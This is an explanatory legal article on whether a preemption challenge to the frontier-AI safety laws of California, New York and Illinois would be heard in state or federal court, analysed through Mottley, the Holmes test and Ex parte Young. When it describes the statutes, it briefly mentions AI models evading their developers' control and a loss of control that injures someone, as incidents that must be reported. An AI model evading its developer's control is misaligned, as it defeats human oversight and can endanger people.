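# Which court can hear a challenge to a state frontier-AI law: the well-pleaded complaint rule, preemption and the Mims test

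## State frontier-AI laws and the courts that could hear a challenge

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A company that objects to one of these laws may argue that federal law preempts, or displaces, it. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. Although the argument concerns federal law, whether a federal trial court can decide it depends on who sues first and for what.

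Suppose the California attorney general sues a developer in state court for a penalty, and the developer argues in defence that federal law preempts the statute. A federal defence does not by itself give a federal trial court power over the case, so a state judge will normally decide it. If the developer instead sues first, asking a federal court to order the attorney general not to enforce the statute, the federal court can usually hear the case, even though the statute and the preemption argument are the same.

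### The three statutes

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier statutes, meaning state laws that impose safety, transparency or reporting duties on developers of the most capable AI models. California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took its present form in March 2026, when the governor signed the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repealed and replaced the original text. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

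The laws share much of their wording, including the definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws address "catastrophic risk," meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a type the laws list, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

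The main duties are to document and disclose information. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must comply with it. Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the risks they find in their internal use of models, by default every three months. Materially false statements about catastrophic risk are unlawful unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

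Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In all three states the limit drops to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts, and to pay a share of the scheme's running costs. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights as the requirement that goes beyond the other two states' laws.

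| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Agency role | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; no power to fine | Office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports, makes rules, and can fine $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security receives reports and can fine $1,000 a day over disclosure statements |
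| Private suits | Employees, for retaliation | None | None for violations of the act; employees can sue for retaliation under the Whistleblower Act |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 |

SB 53 has no effective-date clause, so the date in the table comes from California's usual rule. Under that rule, as summarised in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a bill takes effect in the January after signing unless it is urgent or sets another date.

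Only large developers face the large penalties, though some of the duties also bind smaller ones. In each state, the attorney general has to go to court to collect these penalties. But under the Illinois act (the General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*), the agency itself can impose the $1,000 daily fines after notice and a hearing, and New York's office has the same power. A dispute over a missing disclosure statement could therefore begin before a state agency rather than in court.

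SB 53 lets some employees sue, although state frontier-AI laws are usually summarized as enforceable only by the attorney general. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right to sue for violations, while SB 53 reserves its civil penalties to the attorney general but does not expressly rule out private suits. The employees who can sue under SB 53 are those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If a developer retaliates against one of them for reporting a danger, the employee can sue, seek an injunction in state superior court, and recover attorney's fees if they win. Once the employee shows that the protected report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless.

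Illinois reaches a similar result through its existing Whistleblower Act, under which employees can already sue. The state's AI act adds a clause to that law forbidding retaliation against employees who disclose violations of the AI act. A developer might therefore raise preemption against a former engineer, in a case involving no state official.

The three statutes could tangle state and federal law together because each lets a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. Illinois extends the substitution to the whole act, but only for a federal standard that also requires comparable independent audits. If a developer chooses the substitute, its compliance with state law depends on whether it meets the federal standard. An attorney general who sued the developer for failing to meet that standard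 would be suing under a state statute, but the entire dispute might be about what a federal document means.

### Two court systems

Every state has its own courts, separate from the federal ones. State trial courts hear nearly every kind of dispute, including disputes about federal law, and the Supremacy Clause requires state judges to apply federal law where it governs. A developer that has to litigate in state court can therefore still argue preemption, but a state judge will rule on it first instead of a federal one. The developer can appeal through the state's higher courts and then ask the US Supreme Court to review the federal question, but the Supreme Court accepts very few such requests.

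Federal trial courts, called district courts, have only the powers that the Constitution permits and Congress has granted. The grant that matters most here is federal-question jurisdiction under 28 U.S.C. § 1331, which covers civil actions "arising under the Constitution, laws, or treaties of the United States". Section 1332 covers disputes between citizens of different states over more than $75,000. It does not cover a suit that an attorney general brings for the state, because a state is not a citizen of any state. It could cover an employee's retaliation suit, but not one by a California employee against a company with its headquarters in California.

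Jurisdiction, causes of action and defences are easy to confuse. Jurisdiction is a court's power to decide a case. A cause of action is a particular plaintiff's legal right to bring a particular claim. A defence is a reason the plaintiff should lose even if everything in the complaint is true.

A court can have jurisdiction over a suit even if the plaintiff has no cause of action. If a rival company sued a developer in a New York state court for missing an incident report, the court would have jurisdiction because it hears civil suits of all kinds, but the rival would lose at the outset because the RAISE Act gives it no cause of action. If the attorney general brought the same suit, there would be both jurisdiction and a cause of action, and the developer would need a defence. It might argue that the incident never happened, that it reported in time, or that federal law preempts the reporting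 duty.

Preemption fits this scheme awkwardly because a developer can raise it either as a defense to the attorney general's suit or as the basis for its own suit to stop enforcement. Jurisdiction under Section 1331 depends on how the action arises, and a federal issue somewhere in the dispute is not enough to establish it.

### How federal law displaces state law

Courts sort preemption into express, field and conflict preemption, which differ in how a court finds the conflict between state and federal law. The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) that all three work the same basic way: Congress gives private parties rights or imposes restrictions on them, a state law conflicts with those rights or restrictions, and the federal law prevails.

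In express preemption, Congress states in a statute that it displaces state law. The clearest AI example is a moratorium that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 but that never became law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, it would have barred states and municipalities from enforcing virtually any law regulating AI. Had it been enacted, the dispute would have been over its scope. Such proposals often exempt "generally applicable" laws, and it is unclear exactly what that phrase would cover. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, thinks a court would probably not consider SB 53 generally applicable, because it places new requirements on AI companies in particular. That seems right, and the New York and Illinois acts single out AI developers in the same way.

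Field preemption requires no such clause. It applies where Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left the states no room, and it displaces even state rules that agree with the federal ones. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court held that federal law occupies the field of noncitizen registration. If a federal agency licensed every AI training run above 10²⁶ operations, with its own safety standards, inspectors and fines, a court might well conclude that Illinois could not add a yearly audit, even one compatible with the federal scheme.

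Conflict preemption is narrower. It displaces a state rule when nobody can obey both laws at once, or when the state rule obstructs what Congress set out to do. Suppose Congress prohibited developers from telling anyone outside the federal government about a theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) while an investigation was open. If the theft had led to someone's injury, Illinois law would require a report within 72 hours, which federal law would forbid. Federal law would displace the Illinois duty in that case but leave it in force in others.

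To avoid such conflicts, all three statutes let a developer redact the documents it publishes where necessary to comply with federal law or protect national security. This permission covers only published documents, and a different section governs the incident reports that developers send privately to a state agency. California's SB 53 also states that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The New York and Illinois statutes have no matching clauses. SB 53's preemption clause does not change who wins a preemption dispute, because the Supremacy Clause would have the same effect without it.

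### What there is to preempt with

Preemption requires a federal law that displaces state law, but no general federal statute preempting state AI laws is in force. In July 2025 the Senate defeated an attempt to restrict state regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and an effort that autumn to add a preemption provision to the annual defence bill also failed. Later proposals have not become law either, including a bipartisan draft with a three-year preemption, reported in June 2026 in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Writing after the November 2026 midterm elections, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still treats a federal standard as a possibility under the new Congress.

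A developer suing today would have to base a preemption claim on older statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, but states have enforced their own consumer-protection laws alongside it for decades. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act expressly preempts inconsistent state laws, but it protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided, while a frontier statute penalises a developer for its own silence or false statements. Export controls and secrecy laws might truly conflict with a frontier statute over a particular document. None of these laws comes close to occupying the field of catastrophic AI risk, and a preemption challenge to a whole frontier statute looks weak on present law.

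Many people have nonetheless looked to Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of fifty state ones, but it does not itself displace any state law.

The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. Regulations have the same priority when an agency makes them under power that Congress has given it, but a president's statement of policy does not. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress can preempt state AI laws by legislation, a president generally cannot do so alone, and this order does not purport to.

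The order's text supports that reading. Its main sections are instructions to federal officials, including one to the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The president's advisers are to draft a preempting statute for Congress to consider, which would be unnecessary if the order itself preempted state laws. The order also says the administration must act "Until such a national standard exists", which implies that none does yet. The closing section says the order creates no right enforceable by any party against the government or any other person, so a developer cannot base a claim or a defence on it. The government also needs some other legal ground to sue because, as the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes, executive orders do not give it the ability to bring lawsuits.

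The executive order might still lead to federal regulations. *AI Executive Order Presentation* (Sehgal, 2026), a legal presentation to Vermont legislators, correctly explains that an executive order cannot directly preempt a state law but a federal regulation can. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That is too broad as a general rule about agencies, because courts have long given valid regulations preemptive force. It may still hold up as a prediction about AI, since an agency needs authority from Congress over the subject and it is not obvious that any agency has it.

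The order gives tasks to two agencies. The Federal Trade Commission is to issue a policy statement explaining when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. That theory mostly does not apply to SB 53 and its counterparts, which do not regulate what a model outputs. The one state law the order criticises by name is Colorado's, on algorithmic discrimination. The statement would also give only the agency's reading of its statute, and courts decide for themselves what the statute means. The Federal Communications Commission has the more relevant task, which is to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would directly affect the frontier statutes, but it is doubtful whether a regulator of communications by wire and radio has any power over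 how AI companies report catastrophic risk. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) warns that the administration's likely legal theories may face significant obstacles in court.

The order also threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. This pressures legislatures to repeal those laws, but a state that gave up the money could still fully enforce its law.

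### Objections that need no federal AI statute

A developer also has constitutional arguments other than preemption. Preemption requires a valid federal law that displaces the state law, but the arguments below rest directly on the Constitution and would be available even if Congress had never legislated on technology.

The First Amendment is probably the most serious of them for a frontier statute, because much of what these laws require is speech. The order singles out state laws that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to publish plain facts about its products, and much stricter when the state makes it speak on contested matters. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the state had probably gone too far in making social-media companies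 report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer would argue that an assessment of catastrophic risk is just as much a matter of opinion. California could reply that SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer and requires only an honest account of it. The First Amendment argument is weaker against confidential incident reports than against publication duties, and because each of the three acts is severable, a court could strike down one kind of duty and leave the other in force.

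The dormant Commerce Clause is a limit that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It stops states from discriminating against out-of-state business and, less often, from burdening interstate trade far more than the local benefit justifies. The order's complaint that some states regulate beyond their borders falls under this doctrine. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California law merely because it had large effects on producers elsewhere, and Sehgal doubts that the theory would succeed against state AI laws, which do not seem to discriminate on purpose. New York's act also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Unlike preemption, which depends on Congress having acted, the dormant Commerce Clause applies where Congress has not acted, and Congress can lift the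 limit by authorising the state laws in question.

The Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause forbids a state to treat like cases differently without an adequate reason. Courts demand a very strong reason for distinctions by race but only a rational one for ordinary business regulation. The frontier statutes distinguish by computing power and revenue, so an equal protection challenge to them would be hard to win. The challenge is stronger against a law on algorithmic discrimination, where a challenger can argue that the state is pushing developers to treat people differently by race to even out results.

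If the attorney general sues for penalties in state court, each of these theories is a federal defence. Pleading the First Amendment, for example, would not get the case into federal court any more than pleading preemption would. A developer that sues first can put all of its federal objections into one complaint. The First Amendment claim may well be the best of them, because there is so little federal AI law that could preempt a state law.

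## How to apply the well-pleaded complaint rule

Under the well-pleaded complaint rule, a suit arises under federal law for the purposes of § 1331 only if the federal question appears in the plaintiff's own claim. A federal defence therefore does not get a case into federal court, even when the plaintiff anticipates it and argues against it in the complaint. Lawyers usually learn the rule from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisville & Nashville R. Co. v. Mottley* (1908), a dispute about free railway passes.

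### The Mottleys' railway passes

In September 1871 two Louisville & Nashville Railroad trains collided in Kentucky, injuring a married couple, Erasmus and Annie Mottley. The couple gave up their claims for damages in return for free passes, renewable every year for as long as either of them lived. In June 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, which barred railroads from giving free interstate travel to most people, and from January 1907 the railroad refused to renew the passes.

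The Mottleys sued in a federal trial court in Kentucky for an order making the railroad perform the contract. They knew the railroad would rely on the 1906 act, so they argued in their complaint that the act did not cover passes like theirs and that, if it did, it deprived them of property without due process of law, contrary to the Fifth Amendment. They won. According to the trial judge's 1907 opinion, reproduced in the legal database vLex, the railroad admitted the couple's account of the settlement and argued only that the act now prevented it from honouring the contract outside Kentucky, so the parties disagreed only about federal law.

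The railroad appealed directly to the Supreme Court, where both sides argued the two federal questions, but the Court decided neither. Neither side had challenged the trial court's jurisdiction. The Court raised the issue itself because parties cannot give a federal court power that Congress has withheld. Both sides were citizens of Kentucky, so the suit belonged in federal court only if it arose under federal law. The Court held that a suit does so "only when the plaintiff's statement of his own cause of action shows" a basis in federal law. The Mottleys' cause of action was for breach of contract, a matter of state law. The railroad's defense was the 1906 act, and the couple invoked the Fifth Amendment only to answer that defense. The Court ordered the trial court to dismiss the suit.

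*Tennessee v. Union & Planters' Bank* (1894), one of the precedents behind that ruling, is closer to a frontier-statute case than *Mottley* itself. Tennessee sued in federal court to collect taxes due under its own laws, alleging that the bank would claim an exemption under its charter and would call the tax unconstitutional for that reason. The Supreme Court also found no jurisdiction in that case, because a state tax claim does not become a federal one when one party suggests that the other may rely on federal law.

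The Mottleys sued again in a Kentucky state court and won, both there and on appeal. The railroad took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which in *Louisville and Nashville Railroad Company v. Mottley* (1911) decided the two questions it had declined to answer in 1908. The 1906 act forbade a railroad to accept any "different" compensation from its published fares, and those fares were payable only in money, so a railroad could not accept the release of a legal claim as payment for travel. Congress had made no exception for old contracts, and the Constitution did not require one, because people who make contracts about interstate commerce do so subject to Congress's power to regulate it. The Mottleys therefore lost their passes. The Court conceded that this might be a great hardship and left open whether some other proceeding could restore the rights they had at the time of the train collision.

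### The rule in four steps

A well-pleaded complaint contains only what the plaintiff needs to establish the claim. Most real complaints contain much more, so applying the rule mostly means disregarding the rest. If a complaint contains several claims, each needs separate analysis, because a single federal claim is enough to bring a case into federal court.

1. **Identify the claim.** Work out who is suing whom, what they want the court to order, and which law entitles them to ask for it. The Mottleys wanted an order to perform a contract, and Kentucky law entitled them to seek one.
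2. **List what the plaintiff must prove.** Assume that the defendant turns up and denies everything but offers no excuse. The Mottleys would have had to prove the 1871 agreement, their release of the railroad, and its refusal to renew the passes.
3. **Strike out anticipated defences and the replies to them.** Everything the Mottleys alleged about the 1906 act and the Fifth Amendment goes at this step.
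4. **See whether the claim that remains arises under federal law.** The Mottleys had only a contract claim left.

Lawyers can disagree at the second step about whether a point belongs to the claim or to the defence. It usually helps to imagine that neither side mentions the point. If the plaintiff could still win, the point is a defence. The Mottleys would have got their passes if nobody had told the court about the Hepburn Act, so the Act was a defence. The 1908 opinion relied on the same division, quoting an earlier decision that required the defendant to raise its own defence in its answer and carry the burden of proving it.

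### The Holmes test

Courts usually use a formula for the fourth step that comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Well Works Co. v. Layne & Bowler Co.* (1916). American Well Works made a pump, and its rival Layne & Bowler was telling people that the pump infringed its patent, suing some of American's customers and threatening to sue others. American sued in an Arkansas state court for the damage to its business. The defendants moved the case to federal court, arguing that it concerned patents, which are a federal matter.

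Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, held that it was a state-law case because "[a] suit arises under the law that creates the cause of action" (quoted in *Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, a casebook chapter from the University of Wisconsin Law School). American was complaining of an injury to its trade, and state law decided whether causing that injury was a legal wrong. Although the trial might well turn on whether the pump infringed the patent, Holmes observed that the state could abolish this kind of lawsuit, and no one would then suppose that American could bring it under the patent laws. Justice McKenna dissented because he thought the patent laws were directly involved.

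The Holmes test is attractive because it is quick. A judge can ask which legislature or body of law gave the plaintiff the right to sue, without estimating how much federal law the trial will involve. A casebook on H2O, a platform for open legal textbooks, puts the share of federal-question cases that meet the test at "perhaps 99.9%". That is a teacher's estimate rather than a count, but it gives a fair idea of how rarely federal-question jurisdiction depends on anything else.

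There are exceptions in both directions. In *Smith v. Kansas City Title & Trust Co.* (1921), a shareholder sued to stop a Missouri company from buying certain federal bonds. Missouri law created the claim, but the Supreme Court accepted jurisdiction, over Holmes's dissent, because the shareholder's only argument was that Congress had no power to authorise the bonds. Conversely, in *Shoshone Mining Co. v. Rutter* (1900), a federal statute authorised suits between rival claimants to a mine, but the Court held that such a suit did not necessarily arise under federal law because the right to possession could depend entirely on local miners' customs. A year after *American Well Works*, the Court also used a looser test in *Hopkins v. Walker* (1917), under which it is enough that the plaintiff's properly stated claim "really and substantially involves" a dispute over an act of Congress.

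Scholars have criticised the Holmes test too. Lumen Mulligan, for example, thinks it gives too little weight to the rights on which plaintiffs sue. None of this changes the third step. Courts have argued for a century about how much federal law a plaintiff's claim must contain, but not about whether a defence can supply it. The shareholder in *Smith* could not win without showing that the bonds were invalid, so the federal question was part of the shareholder's own case. *Hopkins* likewise required a statement of the claim "unaided by any anticipation or avoidance of defenses".

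### A penalty suit under SB 53

Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue releases a new frontier model and leaves the required summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments out of the transparency report. It also loses control of a model, which injures someone, and fails to tell the state within 15 days of finding out. An investigation then reveals that, before the release, the developer skipped a safety review promised in its published framework. California's attorney general sues in state court for three violations of SB 53, each carrying a penalty of up to $1 million. The developer admits all the facts and pleads that federal law preempts the statute.

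The complaint might contain the following allegations.

| Allegation in the complaint | Why it is there | Federal question? |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million | SB 53 defines a large frontier developer this way | No |
| It released a model without publishing summaries of its risk assessments | SB 53 requires them in the transparency report | No |
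| It discovered a critical safety incident and did not report it within 15 days | SB 53 sets the deadline | No |
| It did not carry out a review promised in its framework | SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks | No |
| The attorney general may recover up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity | SB 53 creates the penalty and lets only the attorney general sue for it | No |
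| Federal law does not preempt SB 53 | The attorney general expects the developer to argue otherwise | Struck out at the third step |

Only the last allegation concerns federal law, and the attorney general did not need to make it. If nobody mentioned preemption, the state could prove the other five points and collect up to $3 million. The Holmes test gives the same result, because California created both the duties and the right to sue over them. The developer's admissions do not create federal jurisdiction either. They leave preemption as the only disputed issue, but the railroad's admissions in *Mottley* likewise left only the Hepburn Act in dispute. The state judge will therefore decide whether federal law preempts SB 53, and if it does, the developer will pay nothing.

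A defence lawyer might try two ways around this, both based on SB 53. The first relies on the statement that the law "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". The lawyer could argue that this makes the absence of preemption part of the state's case, which the attorney general must prove along with the revenue figure. That would be a surprising reading, because a defendant who wants the benefit of an exception ordinarily has to raise it. Even if a court accepted that reading, under the Holmes test the suit would still arise under California law.

 

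The more serious possibility is that a developer has opted to follow a designated federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules. The attorney general would then have to prove a breach of that standard, and the allegation would survive the third step. The developer could cite *Smith*, and the state could cite *Moore v. Chesapeake & Ohio Railway Co.* (1934), in which an injured railway worker sued under Kentucky's liability statute and relied on his employer's breach of federal safety rules. The Supreme Court held that the suit did not arise under federal law, although federal law had set the standard. *Moore* looks like the better match, since California would have chosen to borrow a federal rule for its own penalty. Holmes made much the same point in his *Smith* dissent, where he compared a state's use of federal law to incorporating a document.

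In November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a state court, the San Francisco Superior Court (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Public nuisance and deceptive business practices are traditional subjects of state law. The four steps would apply to such claims as they do to SB 53, and a preemption defence would not make the claims federal.

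### Federal counterclaims

Besides pleading preemption as a defence, the developer could file a counterclaim (in California, a cross-complaint), which is a claim of its own against the attorney general in the same case, asking for a declaration that SB 53 is invalid. Treating the counterclaim as a basis for federal jurisdiction has some logic, because the developer could have made the same claim in a separate suit if it had sued first.

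The Supreme Court rejected that logic in *Holmes Group, Inc. v. Vornado Air Circulation Systems, Inc.* (2002). Holmes Group had sued Vornado over product design, and Vornado counterclaimed for patent infringement. A specialised appeals court hears appeals in cases that arise under patent law. The justices held that Vornado's counterclaim did not make this such a case, even though it was compulsory, meaning that Vornado had to bring it in the existing case or lose the right to bring it.

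The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Vaden v. Discover Bank* (2009), holding by five votes to four that a counterclaim could not create federal jurisdiction over a state-law dispute, even if federal law alone governed the counterclaim. Discover's servicing affiliate had sued a cardholder, Betty Vaden, in a Maryland court for $10,610.74 in unpaid charges, and Vaden counterclaimed that the bank's fees and interest broke Maryland law. Discover asked a federal court to order arbitration of the counterclaims, arguing that federal banking law had entirely replaced the state law on which Vaden relied. The justices held that the federal court had no jurisdiction because the dispute had begun as a state-law debt claim. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, would have considered only the dispute that Discover wanted to arbitrate, which could have been the subject of a federal suit. The majority refused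 to "dream up counterfactuals" when an actual lawsuit had already defined the dispute.

For the developer, this means that repackaging its preemption defence as a counterclaim gains nothing.

### A limit Congress could lift

Article III of the Constitution lets Congress give federal courts cases "arising under" federal law. Section 1331 uses almost the same words, but the Supreme Court reads them more narrowly in the statute. In 1908 the Court held in *Mottley* that Congress had not given the federal trial court jurisdiction over the case. In 1911 it reviewed a state judgment in the same case because of the railroad's federal defence, which it could do only because Article III covers such a case.

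Congress can change the rule by ordinary statute, and it has done so for particular subjects. In *Vaden* the U.S. Supreme Court pointed to the law on international arbitration agreements, which lets a defendant move a case to federal court on a ground that does not appear in the complaint. In 2011 Congress reversed much of the effect of *Holmes Group* by allowing cases to be moved to federal court on the basis of patent and copyright counterclaims. It has not made a general exception for preemption defences.

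### Should the rule be different?

The first practical argument for the rule is certainty, because a judge can settle jurisdiction on the first day by reading only the complaint. If defences counted, the judge would have to wait for the defendant's answer, which the defendant might later amend. Jurisdiction could also depend on an argument that the court never needed to reach. For example, a developer sued under SB 53 might plead preemption and then win because the incident never happened.

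In *Holmes Group* the U.S. Supreme Court gave two further reasons for the rule. The plaintiff, who brings the case and chooses its legal basis, should also be able to choose a state court. And if responses to a complaint could create federal jurisdiction, defendants could take vastly more cases away from the states. This second concern matters especially for a frontier-AI statute, because the plaintiff is the state, enforcing its own law in its own courts. A regulated company can nearly always think of some federal objection, and if any such objection could move the case to federal court, states could not count on their own judges to hear their penalty suits.

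Critics reply that the rule sorts cases by the wrong feature. It kept the Mottleys out of federal court although only federal law was in dispute, yet it admits a plaintiff with a federal cause of action even if the parties dispute only the facts. The rule also doesn't always provide the promised certainty. In *Mottley*, the lack of jurisdiction went unnoticed until the case reached the Supreme Court, and in *Vaden*, as the Federal Bar Association (2009) recounts, the justices found that there was no jurisdiction after six years of litigation. The rule also gives both sides a reason to file first, since that can determine which judge hears the same preemption argument.

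The best-known proposal for reform came in 1969 from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics that drafts model laws. It would have allowed a case to go to federal court if a federal defence could decide the outcome. The law professor Herbert Wechsler had suggested similar changes in 1948. In *Vaden*, decided in 2009, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress had not responded to these suggestions.

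The proposal would have helped the railroad in *Mottley*, whose defence was both serious and decisive. But a defence that would decide a case may still be unlikely to succeed. Preemption of the whole of SB 53, for example, would end the state's penalty suit, but the argument looks weak on present law. A judge would have to either let the developer move the case to federal court on a weak argument or assess the argument's merits before deciding which court should hear it. Supporters of reform can fairly answer that judges routinely make preliminary assessments of legal arguments, and that a few wasted transfers may be acceptable if federal judges get to hear federal questions.

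How much that is worth depends on how differently the two sets of judges would rule. *Mottley* is weak evidence for the critics here because, in the Supreme Court's view, the federal trial judge misread the Hepburn Act in 1907, as the Kentucky courts later did. The Supreme Court corrected the Kentucky courts in 1911, but it takes so few cases today that a developer could not count on it to do the same.

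Even *Holmes Group* has had a mixed reception. *In Defense of Holmes v. Vornado* (Sitwala, 2004) describes critics who thought the decision would encourage litigants to shop for a favourable court in patent cases. Their main complaint was that the policies behind it make sense only for ordinary federal-question jurisdiction. This objection is narrower than the American Law Institute's and leaves the rule intact for a state's suit under a frontier-AI statute.

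## When the developer sues first for an injunction

A developer that would rather have a federal judge decide its preemption argument can sue before the attorney general does. It asks a federal court for an injunction forbidding the attorney general to enforce the frontier statute against it. Lawyers call this an *Ex parte Young* suit, after a 1908 railroad case.

Under the same four steps that kept the Mottleys out of federal court, a federal court can hear this developer's suit. The developer claims that a state official is about to enforce an invalid law against it. To win, it must prove that SB 53 applies to it, that the attorney general is likely to enforce the statute, and that federal law displaces it. Without the federal-law argument, the developer would lose, because an attorney general commits no legal wrong by enforcing a valid state statute. Preemption is therefore part of the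 developer's own case, and the third step does not remove it, because that step removes only anticipated defences and the replies to them.

### The Minnesota railroad case

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ex parte Young* (1908) began with price controls on railroads. In April 1907 Minnesota cut the maximum passenger fare from three cents a mile to two and set maximum rates for several classes of freight. A ticket agent who charged too much could go to prison for five years, and railroad staff who broke the freight act faced up to 90 days in jail. The companies' managers feared these penalties and refused to sue, so shareholders did. On 31 May, the day before the freight act took effect, they filed nine suits in federal court, arguing that the new rates were so low that they took the railroads' property without due process of law, in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment. One defendant was the state's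 attorney general, Edward Young, who had allegedly threatened to enforce the acts.

The federal court ordered Young not to enforce the freight act while the case continued. He promptly went to a state court to make the Northern Pacific railroad comply. The federal judge fined him $100 for contempt and ordered him into custody until he dropped the state case. Young then petitioned the Supreme Court for release, arguing that the federal court had never had power over the suit.

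Young first argued that the suit raised no federal question. The U.S. Supreme Court found three: whether the rates took property without due process, whether the acts denied the railroads equal protection by setting penalties too heavy for anyone to risk, and whether the acts interfered with interstate commerce. Young called the first a mere dispute of fact about what the railroads would earn. The majority agreed that the facts mattered but held that resolving them would still settle a constitutional question.

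Young's more serious objection relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which stops federal courts from hearing most private suits against a state. The majority answered that a state cannot authorise anyone to break the federal Constitution. An official who tries to enforce an unconstitutional statute is therefore "stripped of his official or representative character" and is responsible as an individual. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the injunction restrained Minnesota and that state courts, subject to review by the Supreme Court, would protect constitutional rights.

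Many lawyers call the majority's answer a fiction because it had to treat Young's conduct as the state's under the Fourteenth Amendment, which restricts only states, but not when deciding immunity. Shapiro (2011), in *Ex parte Young and the Uses of History*, doubts that label because the law has held individual officers responsible for their wrongs since at least the late thirteenth century, even while the sovereign was immune.

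Courts traditionally grant injunctions only to plaintiffs who have no adequate remedy in an ordinary lawsuit. Young said the railroads had one because they could disobey the law once and argue in their defence that it was unconstitutional. The Court thought this unrealistic. A prosecutor might ignore a single violation, and a test case could take years, during which the railroads would lose money they could never recover. Few ticket agents would be willing to risk prison, and a jury could hardly work out whether a whole schedule of rates was too low.

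Some of these reasons are weak in a frontier-statute case. The penalties an attorney general can seek under the three acts are civil, and $1 million is a small sum to a company with revenue above $500 million. *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992) is a closer guide. State attorneys general had warned airlines that they would sue over fare advertisements, and the airlines replied that the federal Airline Deregulation Act preempted state rules on fare advertising. The Supreme Court approved an injunction because the airlines otherwise had to either break the rules repeatedly and risk a huge liability, or break them once as a test and then obey them for years while the courts decided. A developer could make the same argument about penalties that accumulate with each late report or missing summary. The argument is probably strongest against the duty to publish, since winning later would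 not make published information secret again.

### Preemption by a federal statute

The Minnesota shareholders relied on the Constitution, whereas a preemption claim usually relies on a federal statute. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Shaw v. Delta Air Lines, Inc.* (1983) that this difference does not affect jurisdiction.

Two New York laws required employers to provide benefits to employees who could not work because of pregnancy. Delta and other airlines, the manufacturer Burroughs and the insurer Metropolitan Life had benefit plans that left pregnancy out. They sued New York agencies and officials in federal court, arguing that the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) preempted the state laws. ERISA displaces "any and all State laws" that relate to the employee benefit plans it covers. A unanimous Supreme Court held that ERISA preempted one of the two laws in part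 and left the other in force.

In footnote 14 of *Shaw*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who seeks an injunction against state regulation because a federal statute preempts it presents a federal question under § 1331. The Court called federal jurisdiction over suits to stop state officials from interfering with federal rights "beyond dispute". On the same day, in *Franchise Tax Board v. Construction Laborers Vacation Trust*, it had found no jurisdiction over a state agency's suit for a declaration that ERISA did not preempt state law. The Court distinguished *Shaw* because companies subject to ERISA were seeking injunctions against state laws that they said ERISA preempted.

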